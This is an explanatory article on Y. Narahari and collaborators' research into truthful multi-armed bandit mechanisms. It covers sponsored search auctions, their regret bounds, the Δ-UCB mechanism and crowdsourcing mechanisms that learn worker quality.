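# Y. Narahari's Mechanism Design for Learning with Strategic Agents

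## What goes wrong when a learning algorithm depends on self-interested agents?

Mechanism design is the branch of game theory concerned with choosing rules, such as those of an auction or a contract, under which self-interested players will bring about a desired outcome, such as selling a painting to the person who values it most. Most of game theory instead takes the rules as given and works out how rational players will behave. Choosing the rules is harder when the auctioneer also lacks facts that no player can simply report, such as how often people will click on an advertisement. The auctioneer then has to learn these facts by trial while the auction runs, and the players' bids affect which trials take place. Since about 2010, the Indian game theorist Y. Narahari and his collaborators have designed auctions for this situation.

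Narahari served on the computer science faculty of the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bangalore from February 1988 to July 2024. He is now an Honorary Professor there, until July 2029 according to CONNECT's interview *It's difficult to get into IISc. It's also difficult to get out*. His work combines computer science and economics, and his textbook, *Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014), covers the theory behind the auctions. Most of his co-authors on this subject were his doctoral students. The IISc Game Theory Lab's *Ph.D Graduates* page lists Sujit Gujar (2010), Shweta Jain and Satyanath Bhat (2017), Divya Padmanabhan (2018) and Ganesh Ghalme (2020). Akash Das Sarma was at the Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur when he, Gujar and Narahari wrote *Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search Auctions* (2010). A later survey by the group, Jain, Bhat and colleagues'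 *Mechanisms with Learning for Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2016), is motivated by problems in internet advertising, crowdsourcing and smart electricity grids.

### Bandits and bids

A multi-armed bandit is the problem of choosing repeatedly among options of unknown quality, called arms, while observing only the chosen arm's result. Suppose a search engine has room for one ad and must choose between two that pay the same per click. Each time it shows ad A, it learns a little about A and nothing about B. If it settles early on the ad with the better record, it may drop the better ad after an unlucky start, but alternating for too long wastes rounds on the worse one. The engine therefore has to balance exploration, which means showing an ad to learn about it, with exploitation, which means showing the ad that looks best so far.

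Good bandit algorithms explore and exploit at the same time. An upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, for instance, gives each ad an optimistic score, which is its observed click rate plus a margin that shrinks as data accumulate, and shows the ad with the highest score. An ad can score highest because it has a high click rate or because it has been shown only a few times. The algorithm explores less as the margins shrink.

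In the auction version, the agents are advertisers who pay for each click on their ads. Each agent has a private value v for a click and submits a bid b at the start. In each of T rounds, the engine shows one ad and sees whether the user clicks. It collects payments after the last round. Nobody knows the click-through rates μ, the probabilities that users will click on each ad they are shown. The best ad to show has the largest product μ·v, so an ad with a click rate of 0.3 and a value of 1 beats an ad with a click rate of 0.1 and a value of 2. If every agent bid her true value, the engine would face an ordinary bandit problem. Because agents may not, the engine must both learn the click rates and give agents a reason to bid honestly, as Das Sarma and colleagues set out.

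A mechanism has two parts: the allocation, which picks the ad in each round from the bids and past clicks, and the payments. A mechanism is truthful if no agent can gain by misreporting her value, but the definition must also specify what the agent is allowed to know. *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins, 2008) uses a very strong version. It defines a complete click sequence as a record of whether the user in each round would click on each ad, including the ads the engine never shows. Honest bidding must be best for every such sequence, whatever the other agents bid, so even an agent who saw the whole record afterwards would have no reason to regret her honest bid. This guarantee doesn't depend on agents' beliefs about click rates or their attitudes to risk, and it holds even if the rates change over time.

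A mechanism is individually rational if an honest agent never loses by taking part. Social welfare is the total value that the clicks create; payments drop out, because what an advertiser pays the engine receives. Regret is the welfare lost compared with a planner who knew the click rates from the start and showed the best ad every time:

R(T) = T · max μᵢvᵢ − E[ Σₜ μᵢ₍ₜ₎vᵢ₍ₜ₎ ],

where i(t) is the ad on display in round t. Payments do not appear in this formula at all, so it may seem odd that honesty should cost any welfare. The cost arises because only some allocations have payments that make honesty pay.

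### What an honest auction has to charge

Roger Myerson's work on optimal auctions in 1981, together with later work by Archer and Tardos, settled which payments those are. Fix the other agents' bids and the click sequence, and let C(x) be the number of clicks an agent would get by bidding x. If an agent with no value for clicks pays nothing, truthful bidding requires the payment

P(b) = b·C(b) − ∫₀ᵇ C(x)dx.

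The agent in effect pays, for each click, the lowest bid that would still have won it. Suppose a rival bids 1 and the only click goes to the higher bidder. An agent who bids 2 then pays 2 − 1 = 1, the rival's bid, as in an ordinary second-price auction.

An agent who bids her true value v gets a utility of v·C(v) − P(v) = ∫₀ᵛ C(x)dx. This cannot be negative, so the rule is individually rational. Her gain from bidding v instead of some other amount b is the integral of C(x) − C(b) from b to v, which is never negative as long as the allocation is monotone, meaning that C never falls when the bid rises.

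If an agent's clicks C ever fall as its bid rises, no payment rule can make truthful bidding optimal. Suppose a low bid l wins more clicks than a high bid h. The engine must charge at least h for each extra click to stop an agent with value h from bidding l, but at most l to stop an agent with value l from bidding h. It cannot do both, because l is smaller than h.

The integral creates a second, worse difficulty, because computing it requires the number of clicks the agent would have received at every bid below her own. In an ordinary auction the engine can rerun the calculation with a lower bid, but in a bandit auction a lower bid might have put a different ad on the page in an early round, and nobody knows whether the user would have clicked on it.

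Two rounds are enough to see this. A bids 2 and B bids 1. The engine shows the higher bidder first. If the user clicks, it shows the same ad again; otherwise it shows the other one. Suppose A's ad goes up first and draws a click in both rounds. What A owes depends on what would have happened had B's ad gone up in round 1:

| | User would have clicked B in round 1 | User would not have clicked B in round 1 |
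|---|---|---|
| A's clicks with a bid below 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A's clicks with a bid between 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Integral from 0 to 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| A owes | 4 − 2 = 2 | 4 − 3 = 1 |

The engine never showed B, so it cannot determine which column applies. A compromise price of 1.50 rewards dishonest bids in both. In the first column, an advertiser who values a click at 0.90 would gain 1.80 − 1.50 = 0.30 by overbidding and nothing by bidding honestly. In the second, an advertiser who values a click at 1.20 would gain 2.40 − 1.50 = 0.90 by bidding honestly, but could gain 1.20 by underbidding and getting the single click for free.

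This allocation also fails the monotonicity test. Suppose the user would click neither ad in round 1 but would click A's ad in round 2. If A bids 2, her ad goes first, gets no click and loses round 2 to B. If she bids 0.50, her ad goes second and gets a click worth 2 to her, for which the engine can charge at most her bid. So A gains by bidding below 1. A better design can fix this, since monotone bandit allocations with low regret exist, but the problem of the missing click is harder to fix.

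In 2007 Rica Gonen and Elan Pavlov proposed a bandit auction for search ads that they mistakenly believed was truthful. Devanur and Kakade (2009), in *The Price of Truthfulness for Pay-Per-Click Auctions*, pointed out that only one pricing rule would make it truthful, and that this rule depends on clicks the auction does not observe.

### The cost of separating learning from bidding

Babaioff and colleagues proved what the missing click implies for deterministic auctions with a single ad slot. A round is influential if the engine learns something from its click result that can change which ad it shows later. With two agents, a mechanism that is truthful for every click sequence must be exploration-separated, meaning that the choice of ad in an influential round cannot depend on the bids.

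The proof generalises the two-round example. Suppose bids did matter in an influential round, and agent 1 could win that round from agent 2 by bidding more. At the higher bid, the engine does not observe whether agent 2 would have received a click. At some lower bid it would have observed this, and the result would have changed how many clicks agent 1 received later. The integral in agent 1's payment therefore has two possible values, and the engine cannot determine which is correct.

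The theorem assumes that the allocation stays the same when every bid is multiplied by the same number, as in a switch from dollars to rupees, along with a technical condition excluding rules that depend on exact ties. For three or more agents, truthfulness requires only a weaker kind of separation. To extend the regret bound to that case, Babaioff and colleagues also assumed that an agent who changes her bid cannot shift a round from one rival to another. In the 2013 version of their paper, they still listed as an open question whether the bound holds without this assumption.

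Exploration-separated auctions are easy to build. The engine shows the ads in rotation for a period fixed in advance, counts the clicks c on each, and gives all remaining rounds to the advertiser with the largest c·b, where b is the advertiser's bid. Suppose A bids 2 and gets 10 clicks during the rotation, while B bids 1 and gets 30. B wins by 30 to 20 and pays 20/30, about 0.67, for each later click, which is the lowest bid that would still have won. The rotation rounds are free because bids cannot affect them, so the payment formula gives zero. Devanur and Kakade noticed that if advertisers can submit a new bid each round, some might take part only in the free rounds. To prevent this, they scattered those rounds at random.

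How long should the rotation last? If it takes N rounds, it can cost an amount of order N, because some of those rounds go to the wrong ad. An average over about N observations is off by about 1/√N, so the engine may afterwards settle on an ad that is worse by about that much per round, for up to T rounds. Leaving out constants, the total loss is

N + T/√N.

A longer rotation raises the first term and lowers the second. The two are equal when N = T/√N, so N^(3/2) = T and N = T^(2/3). The regret is then also of order T^(2/3).

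No exploration-separated auction can have worst-case regret of lower order than T^(2/3). If two ads' click rates differ by T^(−1/3), telling which is better takes about T^(2/3) observations, the inverse square of the difference. An engine that explores less than this will often show the wrong ad, and losing T^(−1/3) per round over T rounds adds up to T^(2/3). An engine that explores more does badly when the click rates are equal but one advertiser values a click at half what the other does. Because it ignores bids while exploring, it still runs the same long rotation, and every round given to the low-value ad loses a fixed amount. Babaioff and colleagues proved the bound by making this argument exact.

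An ordinary bandit algorithm, which doesn't have to keep bidders truthful, has worst-case regret of about √T. When the best ad leads by a fixed margin, its regret grows only with the logarithm of T. Any exploration-separated auction that achieves the T^(2/3) rate in the worst case still has regret close to T^(2/3) even with such a lead. For a million rounds, with constants omitted, that is 10,000 for the auction and ln T ≈ 14 for the bandit algorithm, though 14 is somewhat too low because the algorithm's omitted constant grows as the lead narrows. The bandit algorithm does better because it keeps learning from every click. The auction that rotated ads for 10,000 rounds has to ignore clicks from the next 990,000 when choosing an ad, even if they show that it picked the wrong one.

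Devanur and Kakade independently found the same exponent for the engine's revenue. They compared this revenue with the expected revenue of a second-price auction with known click rates. The shortfall is of order T^(2/3), compared with √T for ordinary bandits, and they called the extra factor of T^(1/6) the price of truthfulness. For a million rounds, the factor is 10. Their lower bound, proved for two bidders, holds even if the auction may be untruthful with a small constant probability.

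The loss is modest relative to the size of the auction. Regret of T^(2/3) over T rounds is T^(−1/3) per round, which is about one per cent of the value of a click when T is a million and shrinks as T grows. A search engine might accept that. The standard of honesty that produces the loss is more open to dispute. It requires honest bidding to be an advertiser's best choice even if she knew every click in advance, although she bids before any user has clicked. Babaioff and colleagues chose it because weaker guarantees make honesty depend on what agents believe about click rates and how they feel about risk. Relaxing the standard can reduce regret. *Improved Online Learning Algorithms for CTR Prediction in Ad Auctions* (2024) gives a revenue regret of order √T for advertisers who consider only the current round. Narahari's group tried other relaxations, including tolerating small welfare losses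 (the Δ-UCB mechanism) and adding a random component to payments. With Das Sarma, it also studied auctions that sell several ad slots at once.

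## Can a search engine learn click rates and still get honest bids?

A search page can carry several ads, and an ad usually draws more clicks near the top than further down. In 2010 Das Sarma and colleagues extended the theory of truthful bandit auctions to this case. In their model, the engine fills m slots in every round from a pool of k ads, and each ad has a separate, unknown click rate in each slot. A bid can therefore affect both whether an ad appears and where.

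### Why bids cannot settle the order of the ads

Das Sarma and colleagues proved that if an auction is to be truthful for every click sequence, an agent's bid can affect whether her ad appears, but raising a bid that already wins a slot must leave the ad in that slot. They call this condition strong pointwise monotonicity. It applies to deterministic auctions, which use no random numbers, with unrestricted click rates.

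To see why, suppose two possible bids would get an agent the same treatment until some round, when the lower bid would put her ad in slot 2 and the higher bid would put it in slot 1. In one possible click sequence, the user in that round would click the ad in slot 2 but not in slot 1, and nobody would click it later. The higher bid then wins one click fewer, and no payment rule can make honesty optimal when a higher bid wins fewer clicks. The same argument works with the two slots exchanged if the higher bid moves the ad down.

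The engine must also be able to compute the payments, which requires a second condition, weak separation. Raising an agent's bid may add to the click results that influence her later slots, but it must not remove any. The engine then has every result it needs to work out what she would have won with a lower bid. Together the two conditions are necessary and sufficient for honest bidding.

They are also very expensive. Suppose there are two slots and two ads, A and B, and users click either ad with probability 0.3 in the top slot and 0.1 in the lower one. The table gives the expected value created in each round.

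| Values per click | A on top | B on top |
|---|---|---|
| A: 2, B: 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| A: 1, B: 2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The engine always shows both ads, so it chooses only their order, which cannot depend on the bids. The order can depend on past clicks, but those follow the same probabilities in both rows, so the engine can't use them to tell which row applies. Let p be the average share of rounds in which A is on top. The engine loses 0.2(1 − p) a round in the first row and 0.2p in the second. These add up to 0.2, so the average loss is at least 0.1 a round in one of the rows, or at least 100,000 over a million rounds. The loss per round doesn't shrink as the auction runs longer. Leaving the lower slot empty wouldn't help here. Showing only the higher bidder's ad, in the top slot, satisfies the condition but creates 0.6 a round, which is again a loss of 0.1.

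Das Sarma and colleagues gave an informal version of this argument for three ads and two slots. If the third ad is poor, the engine must show the other two nearly all the time, and it then faces the same problem in deciding their order. Regret therefore grows in proportion to T, rather than T^(2/3) as with a single slot.

In the example, the engine can't use the bids because honesty must be optimal even on freak click sequences, in which an ad does better at the bottom of the page than at the top. It couldn't use them even if it knew all the click rates from the start.

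### Three ways to relax the problem

One remedy is to rule out such sequences by assuming that any user who would click an ad in a low slot would also click it in every higher slot. An ad then never loses a click by moving up, so a higher bid may move it up, though never down. Das Sarma and colleagues showed that, under this assumption, this looser monotonicity and weak separation are necessary but not sufficient for truthfulness on every remaining click sequence. The original, stricter pair of conditions is still sufficient. The 2010 paper did not explore conditions between the looser and stricter pairs, and it gave no regret bound.

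Mandal and Narahari (2014), in *A Novel Ex-Post Truthful Mechanism for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search Auctions*, partly filled that gap. They proved that without the assumption about users, regret must grow in proportion to T, even if slots affect clicks only through their position. With the assumption, they found monotone allocations whose regret is about √T if the slots are interchangeable and about T^(2/3) if some slots are better than others. They turned these allocations into truthful auctions by randomising the payments.

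Another remedy uses click rates estimated from past auctions, which both the engine and the agent know. The engine updates these estimates as new clicks come in and uses the updated ones to place ads, but it computes payments from the old ones. The 2010 paper gave looser monotonicity and weak separation as necessary and sufficient for honest bidding in this setting, for allocations that also meet a technical fairness condition. The journal version, *Truthful multi-armed bandit mechanisms for multi-slot sponsored search auctions* (Das Sharma, Gujar and Narahari, 2012), gives one form of separation as necessary and another as sufficient, so it no longer provides an exact characterisation.

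Truthfulness is also weaker in this setting. It holds only in expectation, for an agent who believes the old estimates are right. If those estimates are wrong, the engine may charge her more than her clicks are worth to her.

The last remedy assumes that each click rate is the product of an ad factor and a slot factor, and that the engine knows the slot factors. A click in any slot then helps the engine estimate the ad's click rate in every slot. The example above fits this pattern, with ad factors of 0.3 and slot factors of 1 and 1/3. When the bids are 2 and 1, the payment formula, applied to expected clicks, charges A 0.20 a round for the top slot. By bidding honestly, A gains 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 a round on average. A bid below 1 would get her the lower slot for free, but she would gain only 0.20. Honest bidding is therefore better for A on average, though in a round without a click she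 pays 0.20 and gets nothing.

Das Sarma and colleagues also gave necessary and sufficient conditions for this case, assuming that an agent's bid does not affect the estimate of her ad's quality. They warn in the same paper that truthfulness fails if payments depend on click rates that an agent's bid can influence. The assumption is safe when the engine learns only from rounds that it allocates without regard to bids.

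In their simulation, with 4 agents and 2 slots, the engine rotated the ads for the first T^(2/3) of T rounds and then used what it had learned. For each value of T, they generated 100T random sets of bids and click rates. The worst regret was close to (17/3)T^(2/3) and the average close to (1/3)T^(2/3), or about 57,000 and 3,300 for a million rounds. These results support the T^(2/3) rate but don't prove it. Random draws may miss the worst case, and the regret from exploring already grows as T^(2/3) because the rotation lasts that many rounds.

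In *Truthful learning mechanisms for multi-slot sponsored search auctions with externalities*, Gatti, Lazaric and colleagues (2015) proved that their deterministic auction has regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, when the engine knows the slot factors. They describe honest bidding as optimal whatever the clicks turn out to be. Given the 2010 theorem, that can be true of the clicks from which the engine learns, but once bids determine the order of the ads, honesty can be optimal only on average over later clicks. They also found that if an ad can draw attention away from the ads below it, any deterministic truthful auction may have regret proportional to T, even if honesty only has to be optimal on average.

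### A tolerance for small losses

With a single slot, the strict standard of honesty is achievable, and the price is regret of order T^(2/3). Padmanabhan, Bhat and colleagues (2017), in *A Dominant Strategy Truthful, Deterministic Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanism with Logarithmic Regret*, kept the standard and changed the way of counting losses. Narahari was one of the five authors, with Prabuchandran K. J. and Shirish Shevade. Their auction, Δ-UCB, lets the engine choose a tolerance Δ, which is a loss of value per round that it is willing to overlook. It works as follows:

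1. Each of the K agents submits one bid. The engine knows T and also v_max, the most that any agent could value a click.
2. The engine shows the ads in rotation, free of charge, for 8K·v_max²·ln T/Δ² rounds.
3. It gives each ad an optimistic click rate, which is the observed rate plus √(2 ln T/N), where N is the number of times it has shown that ad.
4. The ad with the largest product of optimistic click rate and bid gets all the remaining rounds. For each click, its owner pays the lowest bid that would still have won.

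Suppose the two leading ads have optimistic click rates of 0.12 and 0.10 and bids of 2 and 1.50. Multiplying each ad's click rate by its bid gives 0.24 and 0.15, so the first ad wins. Its owner pays 0.15/0.12 = 1.25 per click.

Like the earlier rotation auction, Δ-UCB is exploration-separated, and it is truthful for every click sequence for the same reason. Every ad gets the same number of free displays and hence the same margin, so unlike an ordinary UCB algorithm, Δ-UCB doesn't use optimism to decide what to explore.

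The free period is just long enough to shrink that margin to Δ/(2v_max). An ad whose value per round is more than Δ below the best can then win only if one of the estimates is off by more than its margin. Each estimate has at most a 2/T⁴ chance of being off by that much.

Padmanabhan and colleagues measure performance by Δ-regret. Write W = μv for the expected value of showing an ad, and W* for the best ad's value. Then

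Δ-regret = sum of (W* − W) over the rounds in which W* − W ≥ Δ.

A round adds nothing to Δ-regret if the engine shows an ad within Δ of the best. After the free period, Δ-UCB almost never shows an ad outside that range, so nearly all its Δ-regret comes from the free period. The total is at most 8K·v_max³·ln T/Δ² plus a small constant, so for a fixed Δ it grows at most logarithmically with T. The journal version, *Dominant strategy truthful, deterministic multi-armed bandit mechanisms with logarithmic regret* (Padmanabhan, Bhat and colleagues, 2021), adds a proof that no reasonable algorithm can improve on a logarithmic rate for Δ-regret.

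### Is the regret really logarithmic?

The "logarithmic regret" in the title is Δ-regret, which excludes losses from ads within Δ of the best. Those losses can add up to ΔT. The T^(2/3) theorem is about ordinary regret, which includes them, so the logarithmic result doesn't contradict it.

Δ-regret can leave out real losses. Suppose K = 5, v_max = 1 and Δ = 0.1, which makes the margin after the free period 0.05 for any T. Users click ad A with probability 0.05, and its owner values a click at 1. They click ad B with probability 0.35, and its owner values a click at 0.20. The other three ads are worthless. B is the better ad, worth 0.07 a round against A's 0.05. But the optimistic click rates will be close to 0.10 for A and 0.40 for B, which gives A a score of 0.10 and B a score of 0.08. A almost always wins, because adding the same margin to every click rate favours high bidders. The engine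 then loses 0.02 in every paid round, or about 19,000 over a million rounds and about 20 million over a billion. None of this loss counts towards the Δ-regret. The journal version nevertheless states that planners incur no loss when the gap between the best two ads is below Δ.

The free period can also be long. With the same K, v_max and Δ, it lasts about 55,000 rounds when T is a million, more than five times T^(2/3) = 10,000. When T is a billion, it lasts about 83,000 rounds, far fewer than T^(2/3) = 1,000,000. There is a saving only in very long auctions or with a looser tolerance.

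What happens if the engine chooses Δ to keep ordinary regret low? With v_max = 1, the guarantee for ordinary regret is roughly

8K·ln T/Δ² + ΔT.

The trade-off resembles the one over the length of the rotation. The sum is smallest when Δ³ = 16K·ln T/T, so the best tolerance shrinks roughly as T^(−1/3). For five ads, it is about 0.10 when T is a million and 0.012 when T is a billion. At the best tolerance, the sum is of order T^(2/3)(ln T)^(1/3), which is the old rate with a small extra factor.

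The journal version also suggests setting Δ = τ/T to keep the total loss from inferior ads within τ. But the free period then lasts longer than the whole auction unless τ is large. For five ads and a million rounds, τ must exceed about 23,500.

Padmanabhan and colleagues defend their measure by pointing out that the T^(2/3) bound relies on gaps between ads of about T^(−1/3), as if an adversary had chosen the ads after seeing how long the auction would last. They argue that in most real markets the gap between two ads does not depend on T. They also argue that a planner has little reason to care whether an ad yields 6.000 or 5.999, and that earlier auctions waste many rounds telling such ads apart.

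This is a fair point about markets, and it describes a case in which Δ-UCB achieves the result in its title. If the engine knows that the best ad leads by at least Δ, no inferior ad falls within the tolerance, and ordinary regret is logarithmic too. But an engine that is still learning click rates usually doesn't know the lead, and guarding against a small one increases regret even when the actual lead is large. Babaioff and colleagues proved that if an exploration-separated auction guarantees worst-case regret of order T^0.9, its regret with a fixed lead must still grow at nearly T^0.2 or faster. Similar results hold for other exponents below 1. An exploration-separated auction can therefore have logarithmic regret with a fixed lead only if it has no worst-case guarantee of this kind, and Δ-UCB with a fixed tolerance has none.

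Padmanabhan and colleagues extended Δ-UCB to several slots, and its Δ-regret is still logarithmic when the engine knows how much attention each slot gets. Because the bids determine the order of the ads in this version, the 2010 theorem implies that it cannot be truthful for every click sequence. Honest bidding is optimal only on average over the clicks in the paid rounds.

### Matching ads to users

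These auctions all treat users alike, although a search engine often has information about the person searching. *Designing Truthful Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits based Sponsored Search Auctions* (Abhishek, Jain and Gujar, 2020) lets click rates depend on such information. Jain and Gujar are former students of Narahari, who was not an author. In each round the engine receives d numbers describing the user, and each ad's click rate is a weighted sum of these numbers. The engine has to learn the weights for each of n ads.

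They designed two allocation rules for a single slot. ELinUCB-SB gives the ads turns in a fixed order, in batches, and drops an ad once its optimistic score falls below a rival's pessimistic one. When a dropped ad's turn comes, the engine shows whichever remaining ad looks best for the current user and does not learn from the result. This rule did well in simulations, but its regret can grow in proportion to T because it eventually drops all ads but one, and that ad may not suit every user.

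SupLinUCB-S, the other rule, has a proven regret bound of order n²√(dT ln T). The equivalent algorithm for agents known to be honest has a bound of order n√(dT ln T), so allowing for strategic behaviour multiplies the bound by n, but it still grows roughly as √T. The engine again learns only from turns in a fixed rotation, but bids influence how long each ad stays in contention, so the auction is not exploration-separated. The T^(2/3) bound does not apply to it because its payments are random.

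Deterministic auctions still face the old trade-off in recent work. Chen, Feng and Zhao (2026), in *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning*, studied a platform that buys from producers with private costs. Their exactly truthful auction explores without regard to bids, then commits, and has regret of about T^(2/3). In their other design, the platform fixes its payment estimates after an initial exploration but keeps learning which producer to choose, which lowers regret to about √T if producers are honest. Under a condition on how close the competition is, a producer can gain only about T^(−1/4) a round on average by misreporting. Ignoring constants, that is about 0.03 a round over a million rounds. They also proved that no auction that fixes its payment estimates this way can achieve a better trade-off.

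Whether such a small incentive to lie matters depends on the bidders. Babaioff and colleagues accepted approximate truthfulness where agents lie only for significant gains. They warned that if agents lie for smaller gains, an agent who expects others to lie may have more reason to lie herself, and the outcome becomes hard to predict.

Exploration may also increase a search engine's revenue. *Auctions Meet Bandits* (2025), an empirical study of sponsored search, points out that exploring can increase competition among advertisers and so raise the prices winners pay. Regret measured in social welfare does not include this gain.

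## Can a buyer learn workers' quality and still get honest prices?

A company that pays people to label images or give expert advice faces the search engine's problem in reverse, because it is buying rather than selling. Each worker has a private cost for doing a task and an unknown quality q, the probability that her answer is right. Workers name their prices, and a worker gains by exaggerating her cost if she still gets the work. Monotonicity now means that asking a lower price never gets a worker fewer tasks. The truthful payment for a task is the highest price she could have asked and still won it.

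Unlike an advertiser, who pays only when a user clicks, the buyer pays even for wrong answers, because a worker bears her cost whether or not her answer is right. A worker's record of right and wrong answers affects who gets later tasks and at what price.

### Buying a guaranteed accuracy

In *An Incentive Compatible Multi-Armed-Bandit Crowdsourcing Mechanism with Quality Assurance* (2015), Jain, Gujar, Narahari and two colleagues considered a company that asks several financial consultants whether a client should invest in a security. The company combines their yes-or-no answers, for instance by majority vote, and wants the cheapest group whose combined answer meets a target accuracy.

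The buyer needs a formula for a group's probability of error. Any formula will do if the error never rises when workers improve and changes only slightly when their qualities do. One example in the paper is an upper bound on the error of a majority vote among s workers:

exp(−(Σ(2qᵢ − 1))² / 2s).

If every worker is right 90% of the time, this bound equals exp(−0.32s), and a buyer who relies on it for 95% accuracy will hire 10 workers. That meets the target but pays for seven more workers than necessary, because a majority of three is right with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

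When costs are public, the buyer can use an algorithm called CCB-NS:

1. All n workers do the first task. After each task the buyer sees the true answer and updates an optimistic and a pessimistic quality for each worker who took part. These are her success rate plus or minus √(ln(2n/δ)/2N), where N is the number of tasks she has done and δ is the chance of error that the buyer accepts.
2. The buyer finds the cheapest group that meets the target on the optimistic estimates.
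3. If that group misses the target on the pessimistic estimates, the buyer adds workers until the larger group meets it, or hires everyone if no group does.
4. Once the cheapest group passes both tests, the buyer stops learning and uses that group for all remaining tasks.

With ten workers and δ = 0.01, the margin is about 0.19 after 100 tasks and 0.06 after 1,000. If the true qualities lie within the margins, the final group is the cheapest one that meets the target. It meets the target because it passes the pessimistic test. The cheapest group that meets the target always passes the optimistic test, so the chosen group cannot cost more than that group.

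The proof has a small gap. The margin is wide enough for one check at a time fixed in advance, but the buyer checks after every task and stops at the first success, which makes an error more likely. Replacing ln(2n/δ) with ln(2nT/δ) fixes this. With δ = 1/T, as in the paper's regret bound, the change at most doubles the length of the learning phase.

### Replacing the exact payment with a lottery

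CCB-NS is not monotone. The buyer chooses the extra workers in step 3 without regard to price, so a worker whose price is too high for the cheapest group may still be hired as an extra. The strategic version, CCB-S, removes this opportunity by hiring everyone whenever the cheapest group fails the pessimistic test.

This works because a worker cannot get more tasks by naming a higher price. Whether her price is low or high, she gets every task while learning continues. Her share of the tasks can first differ only when learning stops at one of the two prices. If it stops at the high price with a group that excludes her, she gets no more tasks. If it stops at the low price with a group that includes her, she gets all the remaining tasks.

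As in the search auctions, the buyer can't compute the exact payments, because they depend on answers it would have seen only at other prices. CCB-S therefore replaces each exact payment with a lottery that has the same average, a method from *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2010).

Suppose no worker may ask for more than 1 per task. Before the first task, the buyer decides at random, independently for each worker, whether to change her price b. With probability r the buyer raises it to a random point between b and 1, and otherwise it stays the same. The buyer then runs the allocation once with the resulting prices and pays each worker her original price b for every task she does. If the buyer raised a worker's price, that worker also gets a bonus of (1 − b)/r per task.

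The bonus replaces the integral in the payment formula. Randomly raising a worker's price shows how many tasks the worker gets at one higher price, and multiplying that number by 1 − b gives an estimate of the whole integral. Dividing by r makes up for how rarely the buyer takes this sample. The raised price is not quite uniformly distributed, because the lottery changes the allocation and the bonus has to match the changed allocation.

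For example, let a worker ask 0.40 for a single task while her only rival asks 0.70, and let r be 0.1. Leave the rival's price alone for simplicity. A second-price auction would pay her 0.70, a profit of 0.30 if her price equals her cost. The lottery gives her:

- 0.40, and no profit, with probability 90%;
- 6.40 with probability of about 5%, when the raised price is still below 0.70;
- no task and no payment otherwise.

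Her average profit is about 0.28, nearly the same as before, but she usually only covers her cost. The buyer makes the draw once for the whole auction, so a longer run of tasks does not average out the randomness in her profit.

Honest pricing maximizes a worker's average payoff over the buyer's draws, for every possible record of right and wrong answers, and an honest worker never loses money. The guarantee assumes that workers care only about their average payoff.

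A smaller r distorts the allocation less but makes the bonuses larger. In the version for contractors without a price cap, the lottery can multiply expected costs by up to 1 + r/(1 − 2r). That is an increase of 12.5% for r = 0.1 and about 1% for r = 0.01, but the smaller r makes each bonus ten times as large. Wilkens and Sivan (2010), in *Single-Call Mechanisms*, proved that no other method that runs the allocation only once and works for every monotone rule has smaller worst-case payments, or a smaller worst-case variance, for the same loss of welfare.

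### What the accuracy guarantee costs

Regret in this model is the extra cost compared with always hiring the cheapest adequate group. It depends on how close any group's error comes to the target, because the buyer must tell which side of the target each group is on. Let s now be the precision this requires in the quality estimates. With δ = 1/T, CCB-S needs at most 2 ln(2nT)/s² learning tasks, on which the buyer hires everyone. For ten workers, a million tasks and s = 0.05, this bound is about 13,400. If s is below about 0.006, the bound exceeds a million, and learning may not finish before the tasks run out.

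Jain and colleagues also proved that any algorithm that does well on every instance must have regret of at least order ln T/s². In a short summary, IISc's *How do we choose among strategic experts?*, the group called the match between the upper and lower bounds remarkable. The bounds match in T and s, but only the upper bound includes the cost of hiring the whole pool for each learning task.

The logarithmic bound covers the allocation before the lottery. The lottery can add expected regret of order rT, so total regret stays logarithmic only if r shrinks roughly as (ln T)/T. For a million tasks, r would be about 0.000014, and the bonus for a worker who asks 0.40 would exceed 40,000 per task.

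Hiring everyone is also costly in a large pool. The simulations used 1,100 workers, of whom 600 cost 20 each and were right two-thirds of the time. The other 500 had random costs between 10 and 20 and random qualities between 2/3 and 1. Hiring all 1,100 costs about 19,500 per task, although about 20 good workers could meet the target.

A variant called CCB-SE drops a worker early if cheaper workers with better value for money already meet the target, even by pessimistic estimates. Its costs fell sharply within a few tasks. CCB-NS settled on a group much faster than a simpler algorithm that tests everyone at random intervals. None of the algorithms missed the target in 1,200 runs.

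These results are less impressive than they look because the simulations used a cruder error bound, which requires 18 workers who are each right 90% of the time to meet a 90% target. The simulations also measured regret against a quick approximate solution that can cost up to twice as much as the cheapest group.

The guarantees also assume that tasks are alike, so a worker's quality stays the same from one to the next, that workers make mistakes independently, and that the whole pool together meets the target. Finally, they assume that the buyer sees the true answer after each task, as an investor might by the end of the trading day. Someone who buys image labels usually never sees the true answer, so the model suits forecasts better than routine labelling. The published version, *A quality assuring, cost optimal multi-armed bandit mechanism for expertsourcing* (Jain, Gujar and colleagues,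 2017), therefore presents the mechanism as a way to hire experts.

### Fixed payments for cautious workers

A lottery is a poor way to pay people for small jobs. In 2016, Jain, Ghalme and colleagues, in *A Deterministic MAB Mechanism for Crowdsourcing with Logarithmic Regret and Immediate Payments*, proposed CrowdUCB, which has no lottery. It hires one worker at a time, and the buyer earns a reward M for each success. Each worker has an index:

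M·(success rate + √(2 ln t/N)) − b,

where t is the number of the current task. The highest index wins.

Suppose M is 2 and t is 200. Worker A has been right on 96 of 120 tasks and asks 0.50, while worker B has been right on 56 of 80 and asks 0.60. Their indices are 1.69 and 1.53, so A wins. Her first payment is about 0.67, the highest price she could have asked and still won.

A wins a block of tasks that lasts as long as she would keep the lead even if she failed every one, which here is 12 tasks. The payment per task falls slightly over the block, from 0.67 to 0.64, and does not depend on how well she does. The buyer pays her when the block ends and then holds a new auction, in which workers may change their prices.

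Blocks save time without changing who does the work. The standard algorithm UCB1, which picks the worker with the highest index before every task, would have chosen A for all 12 tasks regardless of her results. CrowdUCB therefore has the same regret as UCB1, which is of order ln T when the best worker leads by a fixed margin.

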